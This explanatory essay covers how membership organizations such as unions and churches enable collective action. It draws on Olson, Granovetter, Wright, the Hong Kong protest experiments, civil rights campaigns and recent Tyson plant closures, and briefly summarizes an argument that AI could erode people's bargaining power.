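# The decline of membership organizations and the capacity for collective action

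## What an organizational base is and what it does

Membership organizations are groups that people join and take part in, such as trade unions, congregations, veterans' posts, parent-teacher groups and sports clubs. Social scientists call such a group an association if it is separate from the family, the firm and the state, and people belong to it by choice. Most members join for reasons that have little to do with politics. They want better pay, a place to worship or people to spend time with. But when people later want to resist something a company or government is doing to them, they often do it through such a group, because it already exists and they don't have time to build a new one.

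An organizational base is the stock of membership organizations that a population can draw on when it needs to act together. Scholars have argued for decades over how much protests depend on the groups behind them, how far membership has fallen in the United States and elsewhere, and how the losses have affected people's ability to defend themselves.

### A plant closes

In mid-August 2026, workers arrived at a Tyson Foods meatpacking plant in Joslin, Illinois, and found it closed. About 2,500 of them lost their jobs, according to *Tyson Shuttered a Plant Overnight, Laying off 2,500 Meatpacking Workers*, a podcast from Labor Notes, a publication for union activists. They belonged to Local 1546 of the United Food and Commercial Workers (a local is a union's branch for one workplace or district). Members held rallies and asked Tyson to reopen the plant, or at least to give them six months of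 severance pay instead of the two it had offered. "For 11 years, I made money for them," one worker told Clark (2026), in *‘Treated worse than cattle’*.

If the town had no local, and no congregations or clubs either, the workers would have the same grievance and the same use for six months' pay, but only the company would have a list of their names. A worker who thought two months was too little could say so at home, but she would have no good way to find out how many others agreed. Tyson would have nobody to negotiate with and no particular reason to look for somebody. Every week a few more people would leave for jobs elsewhere.

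In November 2025 Tyson announced that it would close its beef plant in Lexington, Nebraska, eliminating 3,212 jobs in a town of around 11,000. Flatwater Free Press' *As Tyson leaves Lexington, a church wonders* describes a couple who both worked at the plant and within a month had moved with their two daughters to Grand Island and found jobs at another meatpacker. By January nearly half of the Spanish-speaking congregation at First United Methodist had left town, well before Tyson ended its last production there, which *Locals ask what's next for Tyson* (Mohler, 2026) reported at the end of July. So the closure was also shrinking the church, one of the places where people who had lost their jobs might have worked out what to do. Donations poured into a local relief fund. The pastor, Elmer Armijo, said that people kept coming to the office to ask for help and that he could give them "just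 a little hope."

A town can also have plenty of groups and still lack a base. Sean Safford's *Why the Garden Club Couldn't Save Youngstown* compares two steel cities, Allentown, Pennsylvania, and Youngstown, Ohio, which had very similar economic histories but have fared very differently since the 1970s. Youngstown had many clubs, but its two big steel companies had ties to all of them, so when the companies failed the clubs failed too, according to *Wharton Professor Provides Insight Into Rise and Fall of Rust Belt Cities*, Hamilton College's account of a lecture by Safford. Allentown's civic organizations had no such direct ties to business, and they survived the collapse of Bethlehem Steel, the city's biggest employer. Two cities are a small sample, and a steel town's fortunes depend on a lot besides its clubs. Still, the comparison is a reason to ask what a group depends on before counting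 it as something its members can fall back on. That question applies to the Lexington church, where nearly every Spanish-speaking member worked at Tyson or knew someone who did.

### Social capital and its three authors

The oldest version of the idea is in *Democracy in America*, which the French aristocrat Alexis de Tocqueville wrote after travelling through the United States in 1831 and 1832. Tocqueville noticed that Americans formed associations for nearly everything, and he thought they had to. In an aristocracy, one rich lord can get things done because his dependants must help him. The citizens of a democracy are equal and individually weak, so they can do almost nothing unless they learn to help one another voluntarily. He also saw associations as schools where people learned a general habit of combining, which they could then use for other purposes.

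In a broad and influential 1988 definition, the American sociologist James Coleman used *social capital* to mean any feature of the relations among people that makes it easier for them to do something. One of his examples was South Korean student radicals, who met in secret study circles with people from the same high school, home town or church. These ties had formed for other reasons, but the radicals could use them. Coleman's definition is also neutral about purpose, so loyalty within a criminal gang counts as much as loyalty within a parish.

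The sociologist Alejandro Portes complained that writers were applying the term "social capital" to so many things that it was close to losing any distinct meaning. Coleman's broad definition makes this easy to do because it identifies social capital by what it achieves. If a protest succeeds, one can nearly always find some relationship afterwards that helped and call it social capital.

The political scientist Robert Putnam, whose *Bowling Alone* (2000) argued that Americans had lost a great deal of social capital, used the term more narrowly to mean networks among people and the norms of trust and reciprocity that go with them. This sense is more useful for studying whether groups matter, because researchers can look for these networks and norms before anyone protests, by counting memberships or asking people whether they trust their neighbors.

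Putnam also popularized the distinction between bonding ties, which join people who are alike, and bridging ties, which join people who differ. The Lexington church had at least the beginnings of both. Its Spanish-speaking members came from several countries but shared a language and, mostly, an employer. The English-speaking congregation was mostly white and had been shrinking. One head minister served both congregations, and any friendships between them were bridging ties. Bonding ties probably get people to turn up for each other at short notice. Bridging ties matter when plant workers need shopkeepers and the school board to care about their severance pay.

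Collective action is action by many people for a result that all of them share, whether or not each of them took part. If a union wins six months' severance for everyone, a worker who skipped every rally gets the same money as one who went to all of them. The economist Mancur Olson used this to explain why people with a common interest so often fail to act on it. Scholars of social movements use the term *mobilizing structure* for an existing organization or network that draws people in anyway. A union local is one. So is a choir or a carpool, if that is how somebody hears about the rally and learns that the man who drives her to work is going.

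### What groups supply before anyone protests

Much of what a protest needs is mundane and has to be in place before the protest starts. People need to be able to reach each other. A union local has a list of its members, and a congregation brings much of its membership together every week. These routines also build trust. Someone who has seen the others bring food and repay loans for ten years has some reason to believe they will also show up when it is risky.

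An organizational base also provides money. A strike is partly a contest over who can go longer without income, and workers with no fund usually lose. Silver's *Forces of Labor* (2003), a history of workers' movements since 1870, describes how British textile unions in the late nineteenth century could finance long strikes across whole regions and even pay for surplus workers to emigrate. Funding from their own members let the unions keep their gains through several downturns. A meeting place matters for a similar reason, since people who want to discuss their employer need a room that doesn't belong to the employer.

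A group can find a meeting room at short notice more easily than it can find leaders. Somebody has to chair the meeting, stop a quarrel about tactics from splitting the group, and report back to those who weren't there. Clubs give ordinary members practice in all this on questions where a mistake does little harm, such as the date of the picnic, and that practice helps when the stakes rise. *Class Formation and the Great Flint Strike* (Murray and Schwartz 2015), on the 1936–37 sit-down strike at General Motors in Flint, Michigan, emphasizes, among other things, how the United Auto Workers' organization on the ground let members decide things democratically and take advantage of local conditions.

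A crowd can improvise some of this, but it has no one entitled to negotiate for it. People at a plant gate can demand a sum, but they can't sign an agreement on behalf of those who are absent or promise the company that the protest will stop if it pays. A recognized union can do both, and part of its strength comes from the state. Silver points out that unions have historically relied on laws that guarantee the right to organize and oblige employers to bargain.

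Few groups supply everything that collective action needs. The Lexington church had trust, a building and a leader, but a church has no standing to bargain over severance. A big union can have money and lawyers while its members barely know each other. Even in Joslin, it is unclear how much of the rallying the local organized. The local's representative did not answer requests for comment from Labor Notes, which is not a neutral observer because it has long backed reform movements inside unions.

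### Structural and associational power

Having an organization is one source of leverage. Being hard to do without is another, and the two often come apart.

Many labor researchers now use the sociologist Erik Olin Wright's names for two kinds of power. In *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise*, Wright (2000) called the power that workers get by forming collective organizations *associational power*. He had mainly unions and parties in mind, but he also counted works councils, workers' seats on company boards and, in certain circumstances, community organizations. *Structural power* "results simply from the location of workers within the economic system." A crane operator in a busy port has it on her first day, before she has met her coworkers. The idea also applies beyond the workplace, to taxpayers whose money a government needs or to officials without whom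 it can't carry out its orders.

Wright argued that associational power hurts employers as it grows from nothing, but starts to help them past some threshold, because strong unions can bargain for cooperation, organize training and make workers more willing to accept new technology. He did not test this theoretical model systematically. If it is right, an employer facing a weak union has good reason to keep it weak, which may help explain why some organizations fail to grow.

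Silver divided structural power further. Workers have marketplace bargaining power when they are hard to replace, because their skills are scarce or unemployment is low, or when they can get by without the wage. They have workplace bargaining power when a stoppage at one point halts a lot of work elsewhere.

Flint is Silver's main example of strong workplace power with a weak union. On December 30, 1936, workers occupied two of General Motors' Fisher Body plants. Unemployment was high, the union was weak, and the strikers had to struggle against a back-to-work movement. But the body plants, along with a third Flint plant that made most of Chevrolet's engines, supplied the rest of the corporation. GM made 50,000 cars in December and only 125 in the first week of February. By March 12 it had signed a contract with the union. Silver argues that the strikers' place in the chain of production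 more than made up for their weak organization. Murray and Schwartz also credit that position, but they give the union's way of organizing a larger share. The two accounts overlap, since Silver also describes a small group of activists who planned the occupation, and someone had to know which plants to occupy.

Factory workers in Paris also held sit-down strikes in 1936. French industry had adopted little assembly-line production, so a stoppage in one plant did less damage elsewhere, but the strikers had an enormous political movement and the enthusiastic support of the working-class suburbs. They won large wage increases, which inflation wiped out within two years. Within three years, the main union federation had shrunk to around a quarter of the 5 million members it had claimed in 1936. Weak leverage at work can't fully explain these losses, because employers had also hit back hard and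 war was coming.

Textile workers usually fared badly. Their industry consisted of thousands of small firms with different owners, so a strike at one mill did little damage beyond it. To do real damage, the spinners of a whole region had to stop work together, which required a strong union. Britain's spinners had one, but most others did not. Silver finds that textile workers produced more big waves of unrest than autoworkers did but gained less from them. How often people protest is therefore a poor measure of how much power they have.

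Each kind of power also affects the other. Silver reports a widespread view that globalization trapped labor in a vicious circle. In this view, when jobs are scarce, unions win less and members lose faith in them. The weakened unions then struggle to defend the welfare benefits that had let people turn down jobs. Employers can also reduce workers' structural power directly. Right after the 1937 Flint strike, GM bought an engine plant in Buffalo so it would depend less on Flint.

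A plant closure is about the hardest case for workers, because a strike threatens to stop production and the company has already stopped it. In *How Tyson's beef plant closure will impact the local economy in Nebraska* (Ashford, 2026), the livestock economist David Anderson says that the American cattle herd is the smallest in decades and that beef packers have been losing a lot of money. A firm in that position may lose very little when a plant stands idle. The Joslin workers' remaining power is mostly associational. It comes from their numbers, the union's standing, public sympathy, and whatever support they can raise at plants that Tyson still needs. That is probably enough to argue over severance, but getting the plant reopened looks much harder.

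### Why writers on AI risk take an interest

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people's labor, taxes and cooperation, and that this need would shrink if AI replaced humans in one role after another. In Wright's terms, people would lose structural power. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage once employers have AI alternatives, and protest to have less effect on states that no longer depend much on their citizens. A slow loss leaves time to correct it, but that would require many people acting together, and therefore organizations, which AI might also weaken. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could give states enough influence over culture to make it harder for people to coordinate, and they envision AI systems replacing coworkers, advisers and romantic partners.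 Their forecast is based on reasoning about incentives, and their closest evidence for the political part is that oil-funded states tend to be less accountable to citizens whose taxes they don't need.

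## Why people who would gain from acting together often do not

People often do not act together even when they share a reason to resist a loss of influence. A Tyson worker who skipped the rallies in Joslin to look for a new job would still get any extra severance pay that the others won.

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not voluntarily contribute to a common goal, even if they all agree on the goal and how to reach it. Many social scientists had assumed that groups pursue their common interests much as individuals pursue their own.

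### What one person's effort is worth

The argument depends on the idea of a public good, which Olson defined as a good that can't feasibly be kept from the rest of a group if anyone in it has the good. A wage rise for a whole plant is a public good for its workers. Let V be the good's value to the whole group, F the fraction of that value that goes to one member, and C the cost of providing the good. That member has a reason to provide it alone if F × V is greater than C.

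Suppose 10,000 workers will each gain $500 if a campaign succeeds. Taking part costs a worker $50 in lost pay and bus fares and raises the chance of winning by 1 in 10,000. Her participation is then worth 5 cents to her ($500 ÷ 10,000) and 5 cents to every other worker, or $500 to the whole group. That is ten times what she spends, but nearly all of it goes to other people, and she is $49.95 worse off.

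If all 10,000 workers took part, at a cost of $50 each, the campaign would be certain to win each of them $500, leaving each $450 ahead. But a worker who stayed at home while the others took part would save $50 and lower the chance of winning only to 99.99 percent, which would reduce her expected gain by 5 cents. On average she is $49.95 better off staying at home, however many others take part. If all the workers reason this way, nobody takes part and nobody gets the $500.

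If $50 of effort produces $500 of benefit, a person who receives one ten-thousandth of that benefit gains five cents and has no financial reason to pay the $50 alone. If only nine people shared the $500 equally, each would get about $56, and any of them would have a reason to pay. This is why Olson expected small groups to do better than large ones. Even small groups tend to do less than would be best for all their members, and the member with the most at stake pays most of the cost. A big landowner may pay for a campaign against property taxes, for example, while people with cottages also enjoy the reduction. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

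Olson argued that a worker has no reason to join a large organization just to keep it from collapsing, even if she sees that it would collapse if everyone reasoned this way. Nobody notices the loss of one person's dues, so her staying away doesn't cause anyone else to stay away. He compared her to a firm in a competitive industry. All the firms would gain if they all produced less and the price rose, but a single small firm that cuts its output just sells less at the same price.

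### Rewards that only participants get

If the union offers a selective incentive, such as a benefit worth $60 to the worker that only participants receive, she is $10.05 better off going. A $60 penalty for staying away has the same effect on her decision. Improving the campaign's chance of success still accounts for only 5 cents of what she gains by going.

Olson used this to explain why some large groups have powerful lobbies. A lobby seeks laws that benefit everyone in the group, whether or not they contribute, so it can't raise much money by promising them. He argued that large economic lobbies are by-products of organizations that people join for other reasons. His best example is the American Medical Association, the main organization of American doctors. Drawing on earlier research, he described how its local societies helped members fight malpractice suits, while outsiders apparently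 paid more for insurance and struggled to find doctors who would testify for them. One doctor who founded a cooperative hospital lost his membership and, with it, his insurance. The association also published a journal that 89 percent of doctors in a Michigan survey received. Members got these benefits in return for their dues, which also helped pay for the lobbying.

An organization can fund lobbying by offering members private benefits, such as insurance or a journal, only if those benefits are worth more than the cost of providing them plus the share of dues spent on lobbying. If a rival offers the same benefits without the lobbying, members can leave and save money. Olson's theory also implies that a lobby's membership is a poor guide to how many people agree with it. He noted that members have a reason to stay even if they dislike the organization's politics, which may explain how some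 leaders can take positions that many of their members would reject.

He applied the same reasoning to unions, arguing that American unions became stable only after they turned from politics to bargaining with employers, who could require workers to join. He concluded that most unions need some form of compulsory membership to survive.

### Unemployment insurance and union fees

Sweden, Denmark and Finland have encouraged union membership by milder means than compulsion. Their unions have traditionally run the funds that pay unemployment benefits, with large state subsidies. Scholars call this the Ghent system, after the Belgian city that pioneered it. Workers can usually join a fund without joining the union, but for a long time many didn't distinguish between the two. These countries have had some of the highest union density (the share of employees who belong to a union) in the world.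 Norway moved to state insurance before the Second World War and has had lower density than its neighbors, though around half of its employees still belong to unions.

Reforms within one country are better evidence than comparisons between countries, because Norway and Sweden differ in other ways too. In the early 1990s a Finnish fund with no union attached began to sell unemployment insurance, the kind of competition that should threaten a by-product organization. Union density fell over the following decade. The economists Petri Böckerman and Roope Uusitalo concluded in 2006 that the new fund was the main reason, and that changes in who had jobs explained a smaller part.

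In 2007 a new Swedish government sharply raised the fees for union-linked unemployment insurance funds and abolished a tax break on union dues. Union density fell by several percentage points within two years, with the largest losses in blue-collar unions. Because the two changes came together, their effects are hard to separate. When a later reform cut the fees again in 2014, most of the lost members did not come back. This is hard to explain if people join only for the material benefits, since restoring an incentive should restore the behavior. Perhaps people had joined partly because those around them were members, and by 2014 fewer were.

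Mark Janus, an Illinois state employee, objected to paying a fee to a union he had not joined. Many states allowed such fees because a recognized union must bargain for everyone in its unit, including nonmembers. In 2018, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Janus v. AFSCME* that no government could require its employees to pay these fees. Public school teachers can now receive all the benefits of a union's contract without paying the union, as employees of private firms already could in states with right-to-work laws.

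Most members stayed, although Olson's claim that unions need compulsion implies that most would leave. The unions immediately lost the fees nonmembers had been paying, and membership has slipped since, but about a third of government employees still belong to a union. National figures understate the effect a little, because many states had banned the fees before the ruling. Unions had also expected the case and spent years talking to members one by one, and a member who does nothing usually stays a member. Unions now have to persuade each new employee to pay for something they could have for free, so the losses may come slowly. Still, members pay hundreds of dollars a year, so inertia alone probably doesn't explain why they stay.

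### Groups that police themselves

Penalties require someone to watch for offenders and punish them. This work is tiresome and benefits the whole group, so everyone would rather leave it to somebody else.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who had solved this problem. Her *Governing the Commons* (1990) compares pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations with others that had broken down. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let a villager send only as many cows to the shared alpine pasture as he could feed through the winter. The official who caught a cheat could keep half the fine, which gave him a selective incentive to enforce the rule.

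Ostrom found that the lasting systems had several features in common. Members knew who belonged and what they shared. The rules fitted local conditions, and the people who lived under them could help change them. Monitors answered to the users, penalties started small and grew with repeated offenses, and there was a cheap way to settle disputes. Outside authorities left the users free to organize. Larger systems consisted of small groups nested inside bigger ones, like union locals inside a national union.

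Villagers can keep a cheat's cows off a shared pasture, but a union usually can't keep a free rider from getting the wage rise it wins. Some of what Ostrom described still applies to unions. Members of a local can see who came to the picket line, and a coworker can easily say a mild word to someone who didn't. Her cases weaken the claim that only an employer or a state can compel people to contribute, provided that members know each other well enough to notice who is missing.

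### Thresholds and critical mass

Workers deciding whether to strike watch each other closely, because it is much riskier to be one of three strikers than one of three thousand. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before she does. At that point, she starts to gain more than she loses by joining. He expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than teachers with it.

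Granovetter's main example is a crowd of 100 people in a square. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot even if nobody else does. Another has a threshold of 1 and will join once one other person is rioting, another has a threshold of 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would join the first rioter. The crowds are almost identical, but a reporter would probably describe the first as a mob and the second as respectable citizens watching a troublemaker.

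Granovetter also gave a general formula. If F(x) is the share of the crowd with thresholds at or below x, and r is the share already rioting, then the share rioting a moment later is F(r). The process stops when F(r) equals r. Very small differences in the spread of thresholds can matter here too. Suppose the thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is 12, the riot stalls at about 4 people, but if it is 12.5, nearly everyone joins.

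An organization can keep collective action from stalling by getting people to promise in advance that they will take part. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the condition for action to spread to everyone. At every level from zero up to one less than the size of the group, the number of people with thresholds at or below that level must be greater than the level itself. The altered crowd fails at level 1 because only the instigator has a threshold of 1 or lower. But if one other person has promised to act whatever happens, her threshold is in effect 0. Two people start, anyone with a threshold of 2 follows, and the riot spreads to all 100. Ten such promises could set off the rest even if nobody else would act until ten people had.

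A strike vote lets workers commit themselves together, so that nobody has to walk out first and hope others follow. Each of them also learns how many others are ready. For the vote to work, they have to believe each other's promises, which is easier in a group whose members have kept their promises before.

Macy and Evtushenko found that chain reactions, in which each person joins once enough others have, are less fragile if people are slightly unpredictable. In their simulations, each person had a small chance of acting too early or holding back too long. Nearly identical groups then behaved more alike, because someone often acted early by chance and kept the chain going. Occasionally a movement started without an instigator. The effect was stronger in larger groups, so advance commitment may matter most in a single workplace, where fewer people could start something by accident. None of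 these findings come from observing real crowds, and it is hard to measure in advance how many others must act before a given person will.

The example of the 10,000 workers also assumes that every participant adds the same amount to the chance of winning. In *The Critical Mass in Collective Action* (1993), the sociologists Gerald Marwell and Pamela Oliver pointed out that early contributions to many causes achieve very little, while later ones achieve a lot. The first few strikers may hardly slow a plant that a few hundred could shut. Such a cause needs a critical mass of people with unusually strong interest or unusual resources who are willing to make the early contributions. Marwell and Oliver also argued that if a good costs the same however many people share it, a bigger group can have an advantage because it is more likely to contain enough such people.

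A critical mass can start collective action, but ordinary members need another reason to join, such as safety in numbers or a selective incentive. A worker who stands to gain $500 if the group wins and to lose $50 by taking part would have to believe that by joining she would raise the chance of winning by at least ten percentage points. Few people in a group of 10,000 ever have that much influence.

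### Experiments at the Hong Kong marches

Olson and Granovetter differ on how a person will respond when she learns that more people are coming to a protest. She may stay home if she mainly cares about the result, because she is less needed, but she may go if she mainly fears being one of a few, because she is safer.

Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, tested whether people's decision to protest depends on how many others they expect to join. Before Hong Kong's annual pro-democracy march on July 1, 2016, they asked students at a Hong Kong university whether they planned to march and how many of the other students in the survey they thought planned to. About 17 percent planned to march. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two-thirds of the students this figure, and afterwards they asked everyone whether they had gone. The final sample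 was 1,234 students.

Students who had guessed too low now expected a bigger turnout, and they were less likely to march than similar students who hadn't heard the figure. Students who had guessed too high expected a smaller turnout and were more likely to march. So people did free ride, at least at this march. But only 3 percent of the sample, roughly 40 people, marched, and the result depends on their choices. Cantoni and colleagues also warned against generalizing, because the march happened every year and the authorities tolerated it, so missing one would not have been a serious loss. They thought that in a single, decisive uprising against a dictator, a larger expected crowd might well draw more people in.

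Only 3 percent went to the march, though 17 percent had planned to. This may be partly because a bookseller who was due to lead it withdrew that morning, saying he feared for his safety. But people who intend to go often don't when they have no one to go with.

In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2021) offered randomly chosen students at the same university HK$350, about US$45, to collect information about the size of the crowd at the 2017 march. Students could ignore the offer but had to attend to earn the money, so it worked as a selective incentive. The researchers made some of the other students a similar offer to count passengers in metro stations, to check that extra money alone didn't change behavior. They also varied the share of participants in each year and subject who received the march offer, from none to three-quarters.

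Among the 849 students with complete data, the offer of money raised attendance at the 2017 march by about 10 percentage points, from a base of around 1 percent. The number of classmates with the same offer made no difference. In 2018, when no money was offered, students who had received the 2017 offer were still about 5 points more likely to march. This lasting effect appeared only where at least half of the participants in a student's year and subject had received the offer. It was about 3 points where half had received it and about 8 points where three-quarters had. Students who had received the offer when almost no one else in their group did were no more likely to march in 2018 than students who had never received it, and possibly less likely.

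New friendships are a plausible explanation for this pattern. Students in the groups with many offers reported more new or closer friendships with politically active people, and they were the most likely to carry out a plan to march. The researchers found no convincing evidence that lasting changes in political opinion explained the pattern, though their estimates were imprecise. They asked about friendships only after the 2018 march, so some of the friendships may have resulted from marching again.

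The results of the two experiments are compatible. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that the turnout of strangers mostly affects whether a protest is likely to succeed or to provoke a crackdown, while the turnout of friends affects how pleasant and easy it is to go. A student may therefore free ride when she expects many strangers to march, but still join if she expects her friends to go. Both experiments relied on students to report their own attendance. The marches were also legal and peaceful, so it is unclear how far the findings apply where a protester risks her job or prison.

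### Identity, duty and enjoyment

Many people who have been on a picket line would say the worker's calculation doesn't describe why they went. They went because they thought it was right, because being a union member was part of who they were, or because they enjoyed it. Some evidence supports this. Most members of public-sector unions have kept paying dues since *Janus*. In the 2016 Hong Kong study, the more public-spirited students were more likely to march, even among students with similar political views.

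Olson anticipated the objection and answered it with the example of the state. Patriotism is about as strong as such feelings get, yet every major modern state has needed taxes because voluntary contributions were not enough. This reply is good but limited, because a state needs a lot of money from almost everyone every year, while a protest may need only one afternoon from a small minority. A sense of duty far too weak to fund a state might still bring enough people to a protest. Olson also wrote that his theory was "not particularly useful" for studying religious and philanthropic groups, which include many of the groups people rely on in a crisis, such as the church in Lexington.

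A defender of the theory could count feelings as selective incentives. A worker who would pay $60 to avoid feeling bad about staying at home will go. But if any feeling can count, the theory fits whatever people do, since anyone who went must have wanted to. It makes definite predictions only when researchers can measure the incentive beforehand, or change it and observe the effect, as they did with the HK$350.

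A narrower version of the original claim survives and is still useful. In a large group, wanting the shared result is rarely enough to make people act, so an organizer needs to know what else will move them and where it comes from. Olson accepted that social pressure works in small groups, and that a large organization can use it if it is made up of small groups. Most people feel little obligation to 10,000 strangers, but a worker may take part to avoid having to explain her absence to the four people she eats lunch with.

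## Whether successful protest depends on organizations that came before it

Coworkers who eat lunch together can bring one another to a picket line without a formal organization. The friendships inside organizations might therefore matter more to protest than the organizations themselves. Sociologists have argued about this for half a century, often over the American civil rights movement, which fought racial segregation in the South in the 1950s and 1960s.

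### Churches and the Montgomery bus boycott

In *Political Process and the Development of Black Insurgency* (1982), the sociologist Doug McAdam argued that Black protest grew out of existing organizations, whereas older theories had treated protest as an outburst by people who had lost their ties to society. As cotton farming declined, Black southerners moved to cities, and the Black churches, Black colleges and local branches of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) there grew. Protests drew both leaders and followers from these organizations. McAdam thought people also needed a political opening and the belief that they could win.

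Aldon Morris argues in *The Origins of the Civil Rights Movement* (1984) that Black churches played the leading role in the movement. A congregation paid its own minister, so no white employer could fire him for speaking out. It also had a hall, a weekly audience and members who were used to giving money.

The bus boycott in Montgomery, Alabama, is the standard example of a protest that drew on existing organizations. On Thursday, December 1, 1955, police arrested Rosa Parks, the secretary of the local NAACP branch, for refusing to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. E. D. Nixon, a railway porters' union leader who had once run the branch, helped get her out of jail and persuaded her to fight the case. That night Jo Ann Robinson, who taught at the city's Black college, used the college's duplicating machine to print tens of thousands of leaflets asking people to stay off the buses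 on Monday. She led the Women's Political Council, a group of Black professional women that had warned the mayor a year and a half earlier of a possible boycott.

The council's members handed out the leaflets on Friday. The city's Black ministers met that evening, and on Sunday they announced the boycott from their pulpits. On Monday almost no Black passengers rode the buses. That afternoon the leaders founded the Montgomery Improvement Association and chose as its president a 26-year-old minister who was fairly new in town, Martin Luther King Jr. That evening several thousand people filled Holt Street Baptist Church and the streets around it and voted to continue the boycott.

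Walking to work is harder to keep up for a year than for a day, and the Montgomery bus boycott lasted 381 days. When the city stopped Black taxi drivers from charging passengers the same as a bus fare, the Montgomery Improvement Association organized a car pool of around 300 cars, and churches bought station wagons for it. Churches also took turns hosting mass meetings, where people raised money and shared news.

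The Montgomery bus boycott ended because of a lawsuit by four Black women. In November 1956 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a ruling in their favor that segregation on the city's buses was unconstitutional. They might have won without any boycott. Montgomery is therefore good evidence that existing groups can start a boycott in four days and keep it going for a year, but weaker evidence that the boycott desegregated the buses.

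### Who went to Mississippi

In the summer of 1964 the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), a civil rights group founded by students, brought more than 1,000 volunteers to Mississippi to register voters and run schools. Most were white students from northern colleges. Local segregationists murdered three participants within ten days, according to the Publishers Weekly review of McAdam's book on the project, *Freedom Summer*.

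In a 1986 article, McAdam compared 720 applicants who took part with 241 who withdrew. All of them had cared enough to apply, so belief in the cause could not easily explain the difference. The participants belonged to more organizations and had done more civil rights work before. They also had more and closer ties to other participants.

This fits the Hong Kong finding that people march when their friends do. But the applicants had chosen their own friends and clubs, and students already determined to fight segregation would probably have joined more groups for that reason. *Rethinking Recruitment to High-Risk/Cost Activism* (2006) examines a risky campaign that Americans joined in the 1980s through a group called Nicaragua Exchange. It confirmed that personal ties mattered but questioned whether organizations contributed anything unique.

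### The sit-ins of 1960

On February 1, 1960, four first-year students from a Black college in Greensboro, North Carolina, sat down at a whites-only Woolworth's lunch counter and stayed after the staff refused to serve them. Within two months students had held sit-ins in every southern state except Mississippi. Morris argued that activist churches had organized most of the sit-ins, while other scholars saw them as a spontaneous wave. Both sides studied only cities where sit-ins had happened, so they couldn't tell whether cities without sit-ins had fewer organizations.

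Andrews and Biggs, in *The Dynamics of Protest Diffusion*, compared 334 southern cities day by day over the first ten weeks of the sit-ins, which reached 66 of them. A typical city that had not yet had a sit-in had about a 0.22 percent chance of one beginning on a given day. A chapter of the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE), a small group with long experience of sit-ins, raised the chance to 0.64 percent, and an NAACP chapter at a college raised it to 0.48 percent. The number of members in the city's main NAACP branch made no detectable difference, although the NAACP was by far the largest civil rights organization.

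The evidence for the role of Morris's churches was weak in this comparison. Andrews and Biggs first estimated that having an affiliate of the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, King's network of activist ministers, nearly doubled the chance of a sit-in, though the margin of error was wide. They later corrected a mistake in the list of affiliates and reported no effect in *From Protest to Organization*.

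The number of Black college students in a city mattered most to whether a sit-in began there. A city with 425 was nearly nine times as likely to have a sit-in begin on a given day as a typical city, which had 16. News also helped sit-ins spread from one city to another. When a sit-in began in one city, the chance of a sit-in at least tripled over the next few days in a city where the first city's newspaper circulated. Charles Jones, who led the sit-ins in Charlotte, North Carolina, heard about the Greensboro sit-in on his car radio. Andrews and Biggs found no example of a protester who first learned of a sit-in from a friend in another city, though friendships clearly helped students recruit each other on the same campus.

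A few committed people could be enough to start a sit-in. The CORE chapter that began the sit-ins in Tallahassee, Florida, had 18 dues-paying members. In Nashville, the leaders came from a small workshop on nonviolence. One of them, John Lewis, recalled that at least 90 percent of the people who came to a church the week before the first sit-in had no training. This looks like Marwell and Oliver's critical mass. Six cities had sit-ins without any civil rights organization at all.

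We can't tell from participants' accounts who was in charge of the 1960 sit-ins. Students had good reason at the time to deny that outsiders had organized them, because segregationists blamed "outside agitators." Established leaders had good reason afterwards to exaggerate their own part. Gordon Carey, whom CORE's New York office sent to North Carolina, had the same reason to exaggerate, but he said of himself and his colleagues, "we were not leaders; we were followers."

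NAACP membership had not helped to start sit-ins, but it does seem to have helped them win desegregation. Biggs and Andrews (2015), in *Protest Campaigns and Movement Success*, followed the same 334 cities until the end of 1961, by which time 90 had desegregated lunch counters. Allowing for other differences between cities, sit-ins in the spring of 1960 roughly quintupled the odds of desegregation by the end of that year, which would raise a 10 percent chance to about 36 percent. An NAACP branch with 354 members instead of 22 nearly quadrupled the odds.

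Store managers were afraid to desegregate alone, so someone had to arrange a deal that covered them all. In Nashville, six stores desegregated on the same day. In most cities, older leaders from the NAACP and the ministers' associations negotiated these deals without the students, and they could do more where they already had contacts among white businessmen and officials. The evidence that the NAACP helped is weaker than the evidence that the sit-ins did. When Biggs and Andrews used another organization's list of desegregated cities, the sit-ins still had a large effect, but the NAACP's effect was no longer statistically significant.

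### The argument that organization gets in the way

Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward took part in the American welfare rights movement of the 1960s and came to believe that organizers of poor people often waste their efforts building organizations. Their book *Poor People's Movements* (1977) argues this from four American movements: those of the unemployed and of industrial workers in the 1930s, the civil rights movement, and the welfare rights movement.

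Poor people have little money and few connections, so they rarely win by lobbying. But they can stop cooperating with institutions that depend on them, as when workers shut down a factory or tenants refuse to pay rent. Piven and Cloward thought such defiance was rare because most people accept their place most of the time. It becomes possible when an upheaval such as a depression disrupts people's routines and makes politicians unsure how they will vote. Governments then make concessions to restore order. How much they concede depends on how much trouble people are causing, and hardly at all on how many have joined an organization.

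On this account, organizers tend to turn from disruption to recruiting members because they mistakenly believe that only a permanent mass organization can protect what people have won. Officials give the new organization money and recognition because they fear unrest, and its leaders discourage unrest to keep that support. Once the unrest ends, officials no longer have a reason to listen, and the organization shrinks. Piven and Cloward thought the National Welfare Rights Organization had made this mistake. In their view, it spent years recruiting members when it could have helped far more families claim benefits, which would have strained the welfare system until the government had to reform it.

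In Wright's terms, they ranked structural power far above associational power. The Flint strike gives them some support, since General Motors' workers won it when their union was weak. So do the large NAACP branches that did nothing to start sit-ins. But disruption alone doesn't explain why a lunch counter stayed desegregated. A store manager who gives in during a sit-in can change his mind when the students go home for the summer, unless someone is still there to hold him to the deal.

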